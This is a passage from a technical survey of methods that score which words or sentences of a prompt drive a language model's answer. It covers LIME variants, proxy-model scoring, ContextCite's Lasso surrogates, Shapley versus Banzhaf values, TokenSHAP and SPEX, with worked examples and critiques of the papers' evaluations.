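An outsider can avoid this problem when the answer is very short. If the prompt asks for "Yes" or "No" and the API lists a few alternatives for the first token, the list will usually include both. For a paragraph-long answer, an outsider has to compare texts or get the probabilities from another model.

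### Borrowing another model's probabilities

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) takes the second approach. It extends gSMILE but calls the closed model only once, to write the answer. A smaller, openly available proxy model then scores that fixed answer under every altered prompt. In the paper's direct comparison with gSMILE, the closed model was OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and the proxy was Qwen-8B. gSMILE called the closed model for each of 60 altered prompts per question, so RoPE-LIME replaced about 60 paid calls with one. The proxy still has to process all the altered prompts, but it runs on the user's own hardware and does no sampling.

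The surrogate's target is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Picov and Goru's printed formula applies this to negative log-likelihoods, which are not probability distributions. The software presumably compares the proxy's next-token probabilities with and without the masked words at each position in the answer.

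A KL divergence is never negative, so it measures the size of a change but not its direction. If masking a word cuts the probability of "safe" from 0.90 to 0.05, with "not" as the only alternative, the divergence is about 2.4. If masking a different word raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99, the divergence is about 0.14, still positive even though that word was evidence against the answer. The change in log probability would have opposite signs for the two words. RoPE-LIME also takes the absolute value of each coefficient at the end, which removes any remaining signs.

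The method weights the altered prompts using Relaxed Word Mover's Distance, which drops one of the two constraints on moving earth. Each word can then send all its earth to the nearest word in the other text, which makes the distance much quicker to compute. The distances are between rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode a token's position by rotating its list of numbers. Picov and Goru chose them because masking shifts the positions of the remaining words, and rotary embeddings preserve relative positions. They also improve on leaving $\sigma$ unstated by setting it to the median distance, so an altered prompt at the median gets a weight of $e^{-1}\approx0.37$.

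But these scores show how much each word of the prompt affects the probability that Qwen-8B assigns to a text gpt-4o-mini wrote, so they explain Qwen-8B's behaviour and may not explain gpt-4o-mini's. In the bank's case, if the proxy did not share the closed model's odd reliance on "regards", "stolen" would get the high score. The explanation would look sensible to the bank, but it would describe the proxy rather than the closed model.

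Picov and Goru do not test for this. They judge the scores by how well they agree with the words people marked as important, and RoPE-LIME beats gSMILE on that test. But the two methods differ in their target, distance and model, so the result does not isolate the effect of the proxy. It also does not show whether gpt-4o-mini is sensitive to the same words as Qwen-8B.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, measured this kind of gap for models with public weights. They gave each sentence or paragraph of a supporting text a leave-one-out score, the drop in the answer's log probability when that passage is removed. They computed these scores with a large target model, Llama 3.1 70B, and with smaller Llama models scoring the same answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the correlation with the 70B model's scores was 0.94 for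 an 8-billion-parameter proxy and 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter one.

These correlations are high, but smaller proxies were less faithful to the target. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how well each proxy placed the target's few most influential passages at the top of its ranking, which is a harder test than correlation when most passages have scores near zero. Still, the small proxies did better than many alternatives that used far more computation.

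These figures may well not hold for RoPE-LIME. All the Llama models come from one developer and share an architecture and much of their training, while Qwen-8B and gpt-4o-mini come from different companies. Liu and colleagues also scored whole sentences and paragraphs, and agreement about which paragraph contains the answer is probably easier to get than agreement about single words.

The approximations in AttriBoT also kept their agreement with human labels better than their agreement with the target model. They could speed up the computation 300-fold and lose only 10% on the human-label test. A proxy can therefore become less faithful to the model it approximates while still matching human labels, and a test against those labels is a poor way to detect the change. This bears directly on how Picov and Goru tested their method.

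AttriBoT also includes a more careful method, in which the proxy discards passages that seem unimportant and the target model rescores the rest. The 8B model's ten highest-scored passages included 85% of those that were unusually influential for the 70B model. A similar method would work with a closed model. The proxy would pick five words, and the user would delete each from the prompt in turn and run the closed model five times per deletion. This takes 25 calls and tests the model the user cares about, but it can't find an important word that the proxy missed.

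### Averaging over a word instead of deleting it

All these scalarizers compare the original prompt with one that has a hole in it. Deleting "of" from "The capital of France is" leaves "The capital France is", and if the probability of "Paris" falls, the cause may be the broken grammar and not the loss of any information. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid the hole. They ask how likely the answer would be if the token at position $i$ were unknown, by averaging over every token that could stand there:

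$$A_i=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{v}p(y\mid x_{i\to v})\,B_i(v)}.$$

Here $x$ is the original prompt, $y$ is the fixed answer, and $x_{i\to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ at position $i$. The sum runs over the model's whole vocabulary. The weight $B_i(v)$ is the probability of $v$ given the rest of the prompt, on both sides of the gap. A language model predicts only from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues obtain this weight from Bayes' rule:

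$$B_i(v)=\frac{p(v\mid x_{<i})\;p(x_{>i}\mid x_{<i},v)}{\sum_{u}p(u\mid x_{<i})\;p(x_{>i}\mid x_{<i},u)}.$$

A candidate gets a high weight if it is likely given the words before the gap and makes the words after the gap likely.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" at probability 0.90. Only "France", "Italy" and "Spain" could appear in the country's position, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and "Paris" has probability 0.01 with either "Italy" or "Spain". The weighted average probability of "Paris" is $0.2\cdot0.90+0.8\cdot0.01=0.188$, so the score for "France" is $\ln(0.90/0.188)\approx1.57$. Now suppose the rest of the prompt makes "of" 99% certain, and "Paris" has probability 0.50 with the only alternative, "in". The score for "of" is about 0.004, because the word adds almost no information to the rest of the prompt.

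A score can also be negative, which means that other tokens in that position would make the answer more likely. Shilpika and colleagues found an example with the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Their prompt used the label "Passage" for a text about a space probe. The model's tokenizer splits that word in two, and the second piece, "age", had a negative score. The model favoured "entence", as in "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model's muddled answer became coherent, and the nonsense label "Passentence" produced the same improvement.

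The evidence for the method is limited so far. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on seven prompts and eight models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared it with LIME and four other methods on six of those models, and report that it did better than the others or came close in most cases. One of the tests replaced the top-scored tokens instead of removing them, which may favour a score that is an average over replacements.

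Unlike gSMILE with its $\sigma$, the method has no settings to tune, but it takes a great deal of computation. GPT-2, one of the older models tested, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a direct calculation for a 30-token prompt requires about 1.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues ran theirs on a supercomputer and suggest summing over only the most probable replacements in future. They also had to make the hardware run deterministically, because graphics processors can return slightly different log probabilities for the same prompt on different runs. The formula needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens as well as the answer's, so it is practical only for models that people can run themselves.

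## Which parts of the prompt should be altered, and how many trials are needed?

Averaging over every word that could fill a gap keeps the prompt intact, but few users have enough computing power to do it. It takes less computation to delete the word, replace it with a placeholder (masking), or replace it with one other word. Each altered prompt is one trial, and the number of trials depends mainly on how many parts the user divides the prompt into.

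### Deleting, masking and replacing

The three options could do this to "stolen" in the message to the bank:

- **Deletion:** "My card was yesterday."
- **Masking:** "My card was ____ yesterday."
- **Replacement:** "My card was delivered yesterday."

(Masking in this sense is separate from the mask, the list of ones and zeros, which every method here uses however it alters the text.)

As with "The capital France is", the answer may change only because the deletion broke the grammar. Language models learn mostly from text people wrote for readers, which contains few sentences like "My card was yesterday." A chatbot that receives one may just ask the customer to explain.

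Removing more words does more damage to the prompt. Of the 64 masks for "What is the meaning of life?", 57 remove at least two words, and one of them leaves only "What the of". Dehghani and colleagues warn that some models respond to a damaged prompt with a fluent answer that is false or irrelevant, which adds noise to the scores.

A placeholder at least marks where something is missing, but it is unusual text too. The model may also infer the missing word from the rest of the message and answer as if nothing had changed.

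Replacing a word keeps the sentence natural, but the score depends on the new word. If "lost" replaces "stolen", the message is still urgent, so "stolen" looks unimportant. If "delivered" replaces it, the label probably changes to "routine". Letting another language model choose the new word doesn't solve this, because its most likely choices may well include "lost", or "stolen" itself.

gSMILE deletes words and sometimes substitutes them. MExGen can insert a placeholder or have a language model write a replacement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, delete text, but they call this a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative. A user who is unsure can score the prompt twice, with two kinds of alteration, and put more trust in the words that come out on top both times.

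### Words, phrases or sentences?

Removing a whole sentence usually leaves grammatical text, which is the main argument for scoring larger units. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue that removing tokens corrupts the syntax and takes the prompt far from normal text, which adds statistical noise to the scores. They also cite the philosopher Gottlob Frege's principle that words have a clear meaning only in the context of a sentence, and conclude that the sentence is the right unit to score.

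The point about syntax is plausible and fits gSMILE's stated limitations, but Rezaee and colleagues don't test it. They ran LIME only on sentences, so we can't tell from their results whether LIME on tokens would have done worse. The philosophical point seems weaker, because a single "not" can reverse a model's answer whether or not it expresses a complete thought, and someone debugging a prompt needs to find that word.

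Sentences also depend on each other. If a leaflet reads, "The tablets contain aspirin. They are not suitable for children under twelve," deleting the first sentence leaves "They" with nothing to refer to.

Phrases are a compromise between single words and whole sentences. Deleting "under twelve" from the leaflet leaves a grammatical sentence, unlike deleting only "twelve". Monteiro Paes and colleagues find phrases with a parse tree, a diagram of which words in a sentence depend on which. Their algorithm splits the tree until no phrase exceeds a maximum length, then rejoins some of the shortest pieces.

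There is rarely a good reason to go below words, although fragment scores do occasionally reveal something, as with the "age" in "Passage".

MExGen also lets users exclude parts from scoring, such as punctuation, very common words, the question or a fixed heading like "Context:". This saves trials, but an excluded part cannot get a score. If the bank had excluded polite closings, it would not have discovered that its model relied on "regards".

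### The smallest and largest useful number of trials

A prompt with $n$ parts has $2^n$ masks, so grouping thirty words into six phrases cuts the number from over a billion to 64. Even when grouped into sentences, a 98-sentence document has about $3\times10^{29}$ masks, so grouping alone isn't enough for long texts.

A linear surrogate for $n$ parts has $n+1$ coefficients, including the intercept, so ordinary least squares needs at least $n+1$ different rows of data. Leave-one-out meets this minimum with the original prompt and $n$ altered ones. If the model samples its answers at random, reliable scores require more trials.

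Beyond a certain point, more trials add little. Dehghani and colleagues tested gSMILE with up to 256 trials on a six-word prompt, which has only 64 masks. Any trials beyond the first 64 must have repeated masks, unless they substituted words. Repeats average out sampling noise, but under greedy decoding they add no information. The 1,024 trials they sometimes used are easier to justify when the prompt is longer, as with a 16-word instruction for solving arithmetic problems, which has 65,536 masks.

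### From sentences down to words

MExGen reduces the number of parts by starting with large units and splitting only the important ones. For a leaflet of 40 sentences with 15 words each, scoring all 600 words at ten trials per part would take 6,000 trials. MExGen would instead score the 40 sentences first, which takes 400 trials. If the user then splits the two highest-scored sentences into words and leaves the other 38 whole, the second round has 68 parts and takes 680 trials. The two rounds take 1,080 trials in total, less than a fifth of the 6,000. The user can choose which sentences to split or have the software select them automatically.

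This can miss an important word if its sentence gets a low score in the first round. That could happen if the leaflet gives the same warning twice, so that deleting only one copy changes nothing.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give ten trials per part as an example for C-LIME, their version of LIME. LIME itself defaults to several thousand trials, regardless of the number of parts. Ten is only a rule of thumb, for which Picov and Goru cite a 1996 simulation study of how much data logistic regression needs.

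C-LIME also removes at most a few parts at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the one the user wants explained. LIME removes a random number of parts, with every number from one to the total equally likely, so an average trial is missing about half of a 40-sentence leaflet.

Limiting how many sentences each trial removes makes the scores less precise. If 400 trials each remove one, two or three of the 40 sentences, each sentence is missing from only about 20 trials, compared with about 200 if each trial removed a random half. If every answer has the same amount of sampling noise, the standard deviation of a sentence's score is about 2.3 times as large under the limit. A user who can score a fixed answer avoids sampling noise, and so has more reason to remove only a few sentences at once.

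In the MExGen experiments, the limit seems to have done more good than harm. For DistilBart's summaries of news articles, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave an existing version of LIME the same sentences and phrases as C-LIME, and at least as many calls to the model. When they removed the text each method ranked highest, the probability of the original summary fell more with C-LIME's ranking than with LIME's.

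They also compared C-LIME with leave-one-out, which runs only one trial per part. They removed the top-ranked text step by step, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the area under the curve of the resulting change. A larger area means the ranking found more influential text.

| Model and texts | How they scored the change | C-LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBart, XSUM news | log probability | 14.7 | 14.1 |
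| DistilBart, CNN/Daily Mail news | log probability | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions | log probability | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM news | text only | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail news | text only | 31.7 | 28.3 |

C-LIME won every time, by only 2% to 4% when the scores came from log probabilities and by 12% to 16% when they came from generated text. Text-only scores are coarser, so the additional trials may have more to correct there. But Flan-UL2 is also much larger than the other two models, which could account for the difference.

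### Random masks when few sentences matter

ContextCite can use fewer trials than there are parts. It explains how a model used the documents in its prompt, usually with sentences as the parts. It never alters the question. Its steps are:

1. Draw $n$ random masks, with every combination of sentences equally likely, so that half the sentences are missing on average.
2. Delete the missing sentences and compute the probability $f(v_i)$ that the model would still give its original answer, where $v_i$ is the $i$-th mask.
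3. Convert each probability to $y_i=\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)}$. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, which a linear function won't respect, but $y_i$ can take any value.
4. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso, and use its coefficients as the scores.

Lasso chooses the intercept $b$ and the coefficients $w$ to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-b-w\cdot v_i\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{k}|w_k|.$$

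The last term penalizes every nonzero coefficient, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A sentence gets a nonzero score only if this improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. LIME uses Lasso to keep explanations short, whereas here it compensates for limited data.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a text of 98 sentences and asked it about the weather in Antarctica. They used 32 trials, whereas ordinary least squares would have needed at least 99. They found that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

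Thirty-two trials can be enough for 98 sentences, but only because almost every sentence is irrelevant. If a single sentence determines the answer, deleting half of the text shows which half contains that sentence. Repeating this with the remaining candidates reduces their number from 98 to 49, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, so seven trials are enough. Random masks work on the same principle but are less efficient than this search.

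Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and on questions about longer texts. They counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the model's statement by a factor of at least two. Even in long texts, the number of relevant sentences was often small. They also measured the surrogate's error on masks they had not used to fit it. Lasso gave an accurate surrogate after a few dozen trials or fewer, while ordinary least squares needed more.

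The assumption that only a few sentences matter is less safe when an answer draws on the whole document, as a long summary does. Lasso may then give a score of zero to sentences that did matter. ContextCite can avoid this by explaining one statement of the answer at a time, since a single statement usually depends on fewer sentences than the whole summary. It uses the probability of that statement given the question, the documents and the answer so far.

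Because ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, most users of closed models would have to run it on a proxy model.

### Sparse-K sampling

RoPE-LIME runs its trials on a proxy, and Picov and Goru set their number, $N$, with the formula

$$N=c\cdot\log K.$$

$K$ is the number of active parts in each altered prompt, presumably the parts left in place. For a prompt with $M$ parts, the experiments used $K=\sqrt M$, $2\sqrt M$ and $4\sqrt M$.

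The cost would be logarithmic in the number of parts, as they describe it, only if $c$ were constant. In four of their five best configurations, $c$ equals $M$. With $c=M$ and $K=2\sqrt M$, a prompt of 100 parts needs $100\ln 20\approx300$ trials, three times as many as leave-one-out. In some of the other settings, the cost grows more slowly than the number of parts. With $K=\sqrt M$ and $c=4K$, for example, 100 parts need about 92 trials.

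The experiments can't show how well any of these settings work on long prompts, because 394 of the 418 examples had eleven parts or fewer. For prompts that short, $4\sqrt M$ is larger than $M$, so $K$ doesn't restrict anything. Sparse-K matched human labels better than leave-one-out on these examples, but its formula also usually gave it more trials. Picov and Goru did not use Sparse-K in their comparison with gSMILE.

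### Training once instead of altering each prompt

The method of Rezaee and colleagues, called ESCI, needs no trials at all when it explains a new prompt. It relies on a network that judges whether a prompt and an answer belong together. The network gives each pair a number called an energy, which should be low for real pairs and high for false ones. Rezaee and colleagues collect 20,000 prompts and answers from the target model, and for each real pair $(x,y)$ they minimise

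$$-\log\frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y)+\sum_{(x',y')}h(x',y')},\qquad h(x,y)=e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Here $E$ is the energy, $\tau$ is a constant, and the sum runs over false pairs $(x',y')$. The loss falls as the real pair's energy drops below the false pairs' energy. In some false pairs, a person or a different language model wrote the answer, so the network learns the target model's style. Other false pairs combine part of one prompt with part of the answer to a different prompt, so the network learns which sentences go together. These mismatched parts get 90% of the weight in training.

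A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences responsible for a given sentence of the answer. The selected sentences should have low energy when paired with that answer sentence, and the rest of the prompt should have high energy. A small penalty discourages the interpreter from selecting too many sentences.

An ESCI score therefore reflects which sentences tend to go together in the target model's prompts and answers, although training can include some calls with masked prompts. The score doesn't come from an experiment on the prompt that the user wants explained, and Rezaee and colleagues accept that it is observational and not causal.

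Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI with LIME on short biographies. Each prompt listed facts about a person, such as "The debutyear is 1993," and the model turned them into a paragraph. LIME deleted whole facts and used BERTScore to compare the new text with a chosen sentence from the original paragraph. To test each method, they gave the model only the facts that the method selected, then only the remaining facts, and measured how well each new text preserved the chosen sentence. The table shows the difference between the two results, so higher is better.

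| How they measured preservation | Model | ESCI | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Entailment | Gemma-2-9B | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| Embedding similarity | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.301 |
| Embedding similarity | Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.298 |
| Log probability | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.421 |
| Log probability | Gemma-2-9B | 0.204 | 0.421 |

LIME did better than ESCI in all six comparisons. Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the most important measure, and the two methods are close on it. They attribute LIME's large lead on the other measures to overlapping wording. But ESCI is no more accurate even on entailment, so the case for using it is that it takes less computation.

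They calculate that ESCI makes up for its 20,000 initial calls after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses 1,000 calls per prompt. But their prompts average about 15 sentences, so ten trials per sentence would take only 150 calls, and ESCI would need about 133 prompts to make up for its initial calls. It also needs about 30 hours of training on two graphics processors, and the trained networks work only for the task they were trained on. It could suit a company that checks thousands of similar prompts, but not someone who wants to explain a single puzzling answer.

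### How long the trials take

Dehghani and colleagues timed LIME and gSMILE with 60 trials per prompt:

| Model | LIME | gSMILE | gSMILE, per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 Instruct Turbo (70B) | 113 s | 119 s | 2.0 s |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 157 s | 171 s | 2.8 s |
| Claude 2.1 | 355 s | 373 s | 6.2 s |

They attribute gSMILE's longer run times mainly to the Wasserstein distance, but the difference is only 5% to 9%. The methods spend nearly all their time on steps they share, presumably waiting for the model's answers. Running fewer trials, or several at the same time, would therefore make gSMILE faster, while a simpler distance would hardly help. At the same speed, 1,024 trials would take from 34 minutes with LLaMA to an hour and three quarters with Claude 2.1. These are old models, and current ones will have different speeds.

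### Choosing for a short instruction or a long document

For an instruction of up to about eight words, the user can treat each word as a unit and run every mask. Six words take 64 trials, or two to seven minutes at the speeds above. For an instruction of 10 to 30 words, it is better to group fixed expressions into phrases and remove only one to three parts at a time. Leave-one-out needs few trials, so it works well as a first pass, and ten trials per part is reasonable if the answers vary from run to run. Before trusting a high score for a small word such as "of", the user should read the altered prompts and try a replacement that keeps the sentence grammatical.

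For a long document, the user should leave the question unchanged and score sentences, or paragraphs if there are hundreds of sentences. If the probability of a fixed answer is available, ContextCite's random masks with Lasso probably give the best results for the number of trials, as long as the user explains one statement at a time. If only the output text is available, it is safer to remove a few sentences per trial, then score words only within the highest-scoring sentences.

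No formula gives the right number of trials for every document. A practical test is to run the method twice with different random masks. If the most important sentences differ between the two runs, there were too few trials.

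## What does a linear surrogate miss when words depend on one another?

More trials make a linear surrogate's coefficients more stable, but they can't fix errors caused by its linear form. The surrogate gives each word one coefficient and adds the coefficients up, which assumes that a word has the same effect whatever else the prompt contains. In language, words often interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on another.

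### "Not good"

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of the film review "not good" on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives invented ratings for all four versions of the review, along with the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted with equal weights.

| Review | Rating | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| not good | −1 | −0.5 |
| good | 1 | 0.5 |
| not | 0 | −0.5 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.5 |

As before, each coefficient is the average rating with the word minus the average rating without it. For "not" this is $-0.5-0.5=-1$. For "good" it is $0-0=0$, so a heat map would leave "good" blank. Yet adding "good" raises the rating by one point when "not" is missing and lowers it by one point when "not" is present, so the two effects cancel in the average. A model that ignored "good" could have the same surrogate.

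The surrogate fits poorly, but the user can at least see this from the $R^2$ of 0.5. More trials would not improve the fit because every mask has already been tried.

Leave-one-out has a different problem in that its scores may not add up to the total change in rating. Removing each word in turn gives "not" a score of −2 and "good" a score of −1. These sum to −3, but the full review's rating is only 1 below an empty review's.

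A surrogate with a term for the pair fits all four rows. If $n$ and $g$ are 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise, the rating is $g-2ng$. Adding such terms is harder for longer prompts because there are so many possible ones. Thirty words form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value keeps one score per word but averages the word's effect over different contexts. Imagine starting with an empty prompt and adding the words one at a time in a random order, with each word going into its usual place in the sentence. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it arrives, over all possible orders. In the notation of *NeuroGame Transformer* (2026),

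$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the numerical output when the prompt contains only the words in $S$. The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the words, and $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of words that come before word $i$ in $\pi$.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it changes the rating by 0 and "good" then changes it by −1. If "good" is added first, it changes the rating by 1 and "not" then changes it by −2. Averaging each word's changes gives Shapley values of −1 for "not" and 0 for "good". They add up to −1, the difference between the full and empty reviews, as Shapley values always do. But a single number per word can't show that the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present, so "good" gets 0 even though it changes the rating in both orders.

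### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, apply this idea to prompts. Their method, which can score tokens or larger pieces of text, has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full prompt and keep the answer.
2. Run it on every prompt with one part missing, and on a random sample of other combinations.
3. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original one.
4. Score each part by the average similarity when it is present minus the average similarity when it is absent, then normalise the scores.

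The similarity measure is the cosine between TF-IDF vectors. These represent a text by counting its words, with more weight on words that are rare across the texts. The measure only recognises exact matches, so "safe" and "safely" are as different as "safe" and "banana". In the leaflet example, plain word counts give the reversed answer a similarity of 0.93 to the original and the harmless paraphrase only 0.50, so this measure has the same blind spot as gSMILE's distance. (The rarity weights would change these figures somewhat.)

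Horovicz and Goldshmidt describe the result as an estimate of the Shapley value. If the masks are a uniform random sample, the score in step 4 actually estimates a different quantity, the Banzhaf value:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big].$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ words. The Banzhaf value weights every combination of the other words equally, so typically about half of those words are present. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every *number* of words already present, so nearly empty and nearly complete prompts count for much more. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) estimates Banzhaf values efficiently by subtracting the average without a part from the average with it, and *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) gives the same formula.

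Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when three parts of a prompt interact. Suppose a model can work out the weekday of "4 July 1776" only if it has the day, the month and the year, and $v$ is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley calculation credits whichever part is added last. Each part comes last in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3. The Banzhaf calculation averages over the four combinations of the other two parts, and adding "July" changes $v$ in only one of them. The same is true of the day and the year, so each part scores 1/4 and the three values add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

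If only two parts had to be present together, each would score 1/2 under both methods. When $k$ parts are all needed, each has a Shapley value of $1/k$ and a Banzhaf value of $1/2^{k-1}$. For ten parts, these values are 1/10 and 1/512.

Repetition has the same effect. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) derives this for redundant training data, and the same mathematics applies to prompts. If a leaflet gives the same warning in five sentences and any one of them is enough, each sentence gets a Shapley value of 1/5, a Banzhaf value of 1/16 and a leave-one-out score of zero.

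The distinction between Shapley values and Banzhaf values hardly matters for many short prompts. In "capital France please", only "capital" and "France" interact, so the coefficients of −0.30, −0.50 and −0.05 are both. For any prompt, the coefficients are Banzhaf values if the regression includes every mask and weights them equally, a result that Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit to Hammer and Holzman. A regression can also produce Shapley values, but only with particular weights and a constraint that the scores add up to the total.

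TokenSHAP with uniform masks estimates the same thing as an equal-weight linear surrogate fitted to the same similarities, so it has the limits of a linear surrogate despite its basis in game theory. Horovicz and Goldshmidt say the method captures interdependence between tokens, but they also list its assumption that contributions add up as a limitation.

### When the sample is small

TokenSHAP's masks are not quite uniformly distributed, because step 2 always includes every prompt with one part missing. When the random sample is small, these prompts dominate the averages.

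In the extreme case there are no random masks. In the "capital France please" example, with similarity defined as 1 minus the distance, the prompts without "capital", "France" and "please" have similarities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.95. The score for "please" is the average similarity of the two prompts that contain it minus the similarity of the one that doesn't, or $0.50-0.95=-0.45$. "Capital" gets 0.075 and "France" gets 0.375. The order is right, but before normalisation "please" has the largest score in absolute value, and a red-and-blue heat map could shade it as strong evidence against the answer. This happens because the averages don't include the full prompt, which has a similarity of 1.

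(The printed algorithm would never add random masks, since it caps the total at $n$. This must be a misprint, because the experiments vary the size of the random sample.)

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested how many masks the method needs by comparing its scores with "true Shapley values". They give no separate formula for the true values, so these may also be Banzhaf values. The estimates became more accurate than those from small samples once the sample covered about 40% of all masks. A sample that large requires about 400 model calls for a ten-word prompt and about 420,000 for a twenty-word one.

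### The random-word test

In the main test of TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions. A good method should give the inserted words lower scores than the original ones. They compared TokenSHAP with random scores and with the scores the language model Llama 3 gave when they asked it which words mattered.

| Method | Mean score of real words minus inserted words |
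|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.017 |
| Asking Llama 3 | 0.019 |
| TokenSHAP | 0.033 |

TokenSHAP had the largest gap, which is mild evidence that its scores contain some information. But random scores should have a gap of about zero, and their gap was half as large as TokenSHAP's. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't report the number of prompts or a significance test, so we can't tell how much of the 0.033 is also due to chance. Their conclusion that TokenSHAP "significantly excelled" seems much too strong.

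The test also doesn't compare TokenSHAP with leave-one-out or LIME, so it gives no reason to prefer TokenSHAP to either. A randomly inserted word may change the model's answer, in which case a low score for it would be wrong. Nor does the test support the claim in the paper's abstract of better alignment with human judgments, because it uses randomly inserted words rather than human labels.

### SPEX: a surrogate with interactions

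A surrogate can include the interactions that matter instead of averaging them away. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive scores to "never" and to "fails", but the praise comes from the two words together.

SPEX writes the output as a sum with one coefficient for every set of words, known as a Fourier representation:

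$$f(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T).$$

$S$ is the set of words left in the prompt and $F(T)$ is the coefficient for the set $T$. Each $T$ adds $F(T)$ to the model's output if $S$ contains an even number of the words in $T$, and subtracts $F(T)$ if it contains an odd number.

Two words have four coefficients: one for the empty set, one for each word and one for the pair. Let $s_n$ be 1 if "not" is missing and −1 if it is present, and define $s_g$ in the same way for "good". For the ratings in the table, the constant and the coefficient for "good" are both zero, which leaves

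$$f=0.5\,s_n-0.5\,s_n s_g.$$

For the full review, both $s_n$ and $s_g$ are −1, so $f=-0.5-0.5=-1$, as it should be. The linear surrogate contains only the first term, so it misses the second. A word's Banzhaf value is −2 times its own coefficient, so the pair's coefficient does not affect it.

Three words have eight coefficients (a constant, three single words, three pairs and one triple), and $n$ words have $2^n$. SPEX assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve only a few words each. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) separately checked 20 inputs and also found only a few large interactions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail on prompts without this structure.

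To find the large coefficients, SPEX chooses its masks so that the results can be combined into sums of groups of coefficients. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain only one. SPEX must then identify the set of words that this coefficient belongs to. Suppose the set is {"not", "good"}. Flipping "not" in every mask, removing it where it was present and adding it where it was missing, reverses the sign of the sum, while flipping a word outside the set leaves the sign unchanged. Flipping each word in turn would identify the set, but SPEX saves trials by flipping many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code. The code also lets SPEX recover the right set when noise corrupts some of the signs.

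Kang and colleagues tested this on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small classifier, and on 100 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table shows how well each surrogate predicted the output for random masks, measured by $R^2$.

| Texts | Length | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.66 | 0.87 |
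| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX did better than LIME at every length, sometimes by a wide margin. The result for short HotpotQA texts raises particular concern about linear surrogates, because these questions require combining facts from several sentences, which people often use language models to do.

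SHAP's scores had a negative $R^2$ in most groups, meaning they predicted the output worse than its average would. This test is somewhat unfair to SHAP, because its scores are supposed to add up to the full prompt's output, not to predict the output for other masks. The test masks also remove about half of the text, so these figures don't measure what happens when only a few words are missing, which may matter more to a user who wants to explain the answer to a complete prompt.

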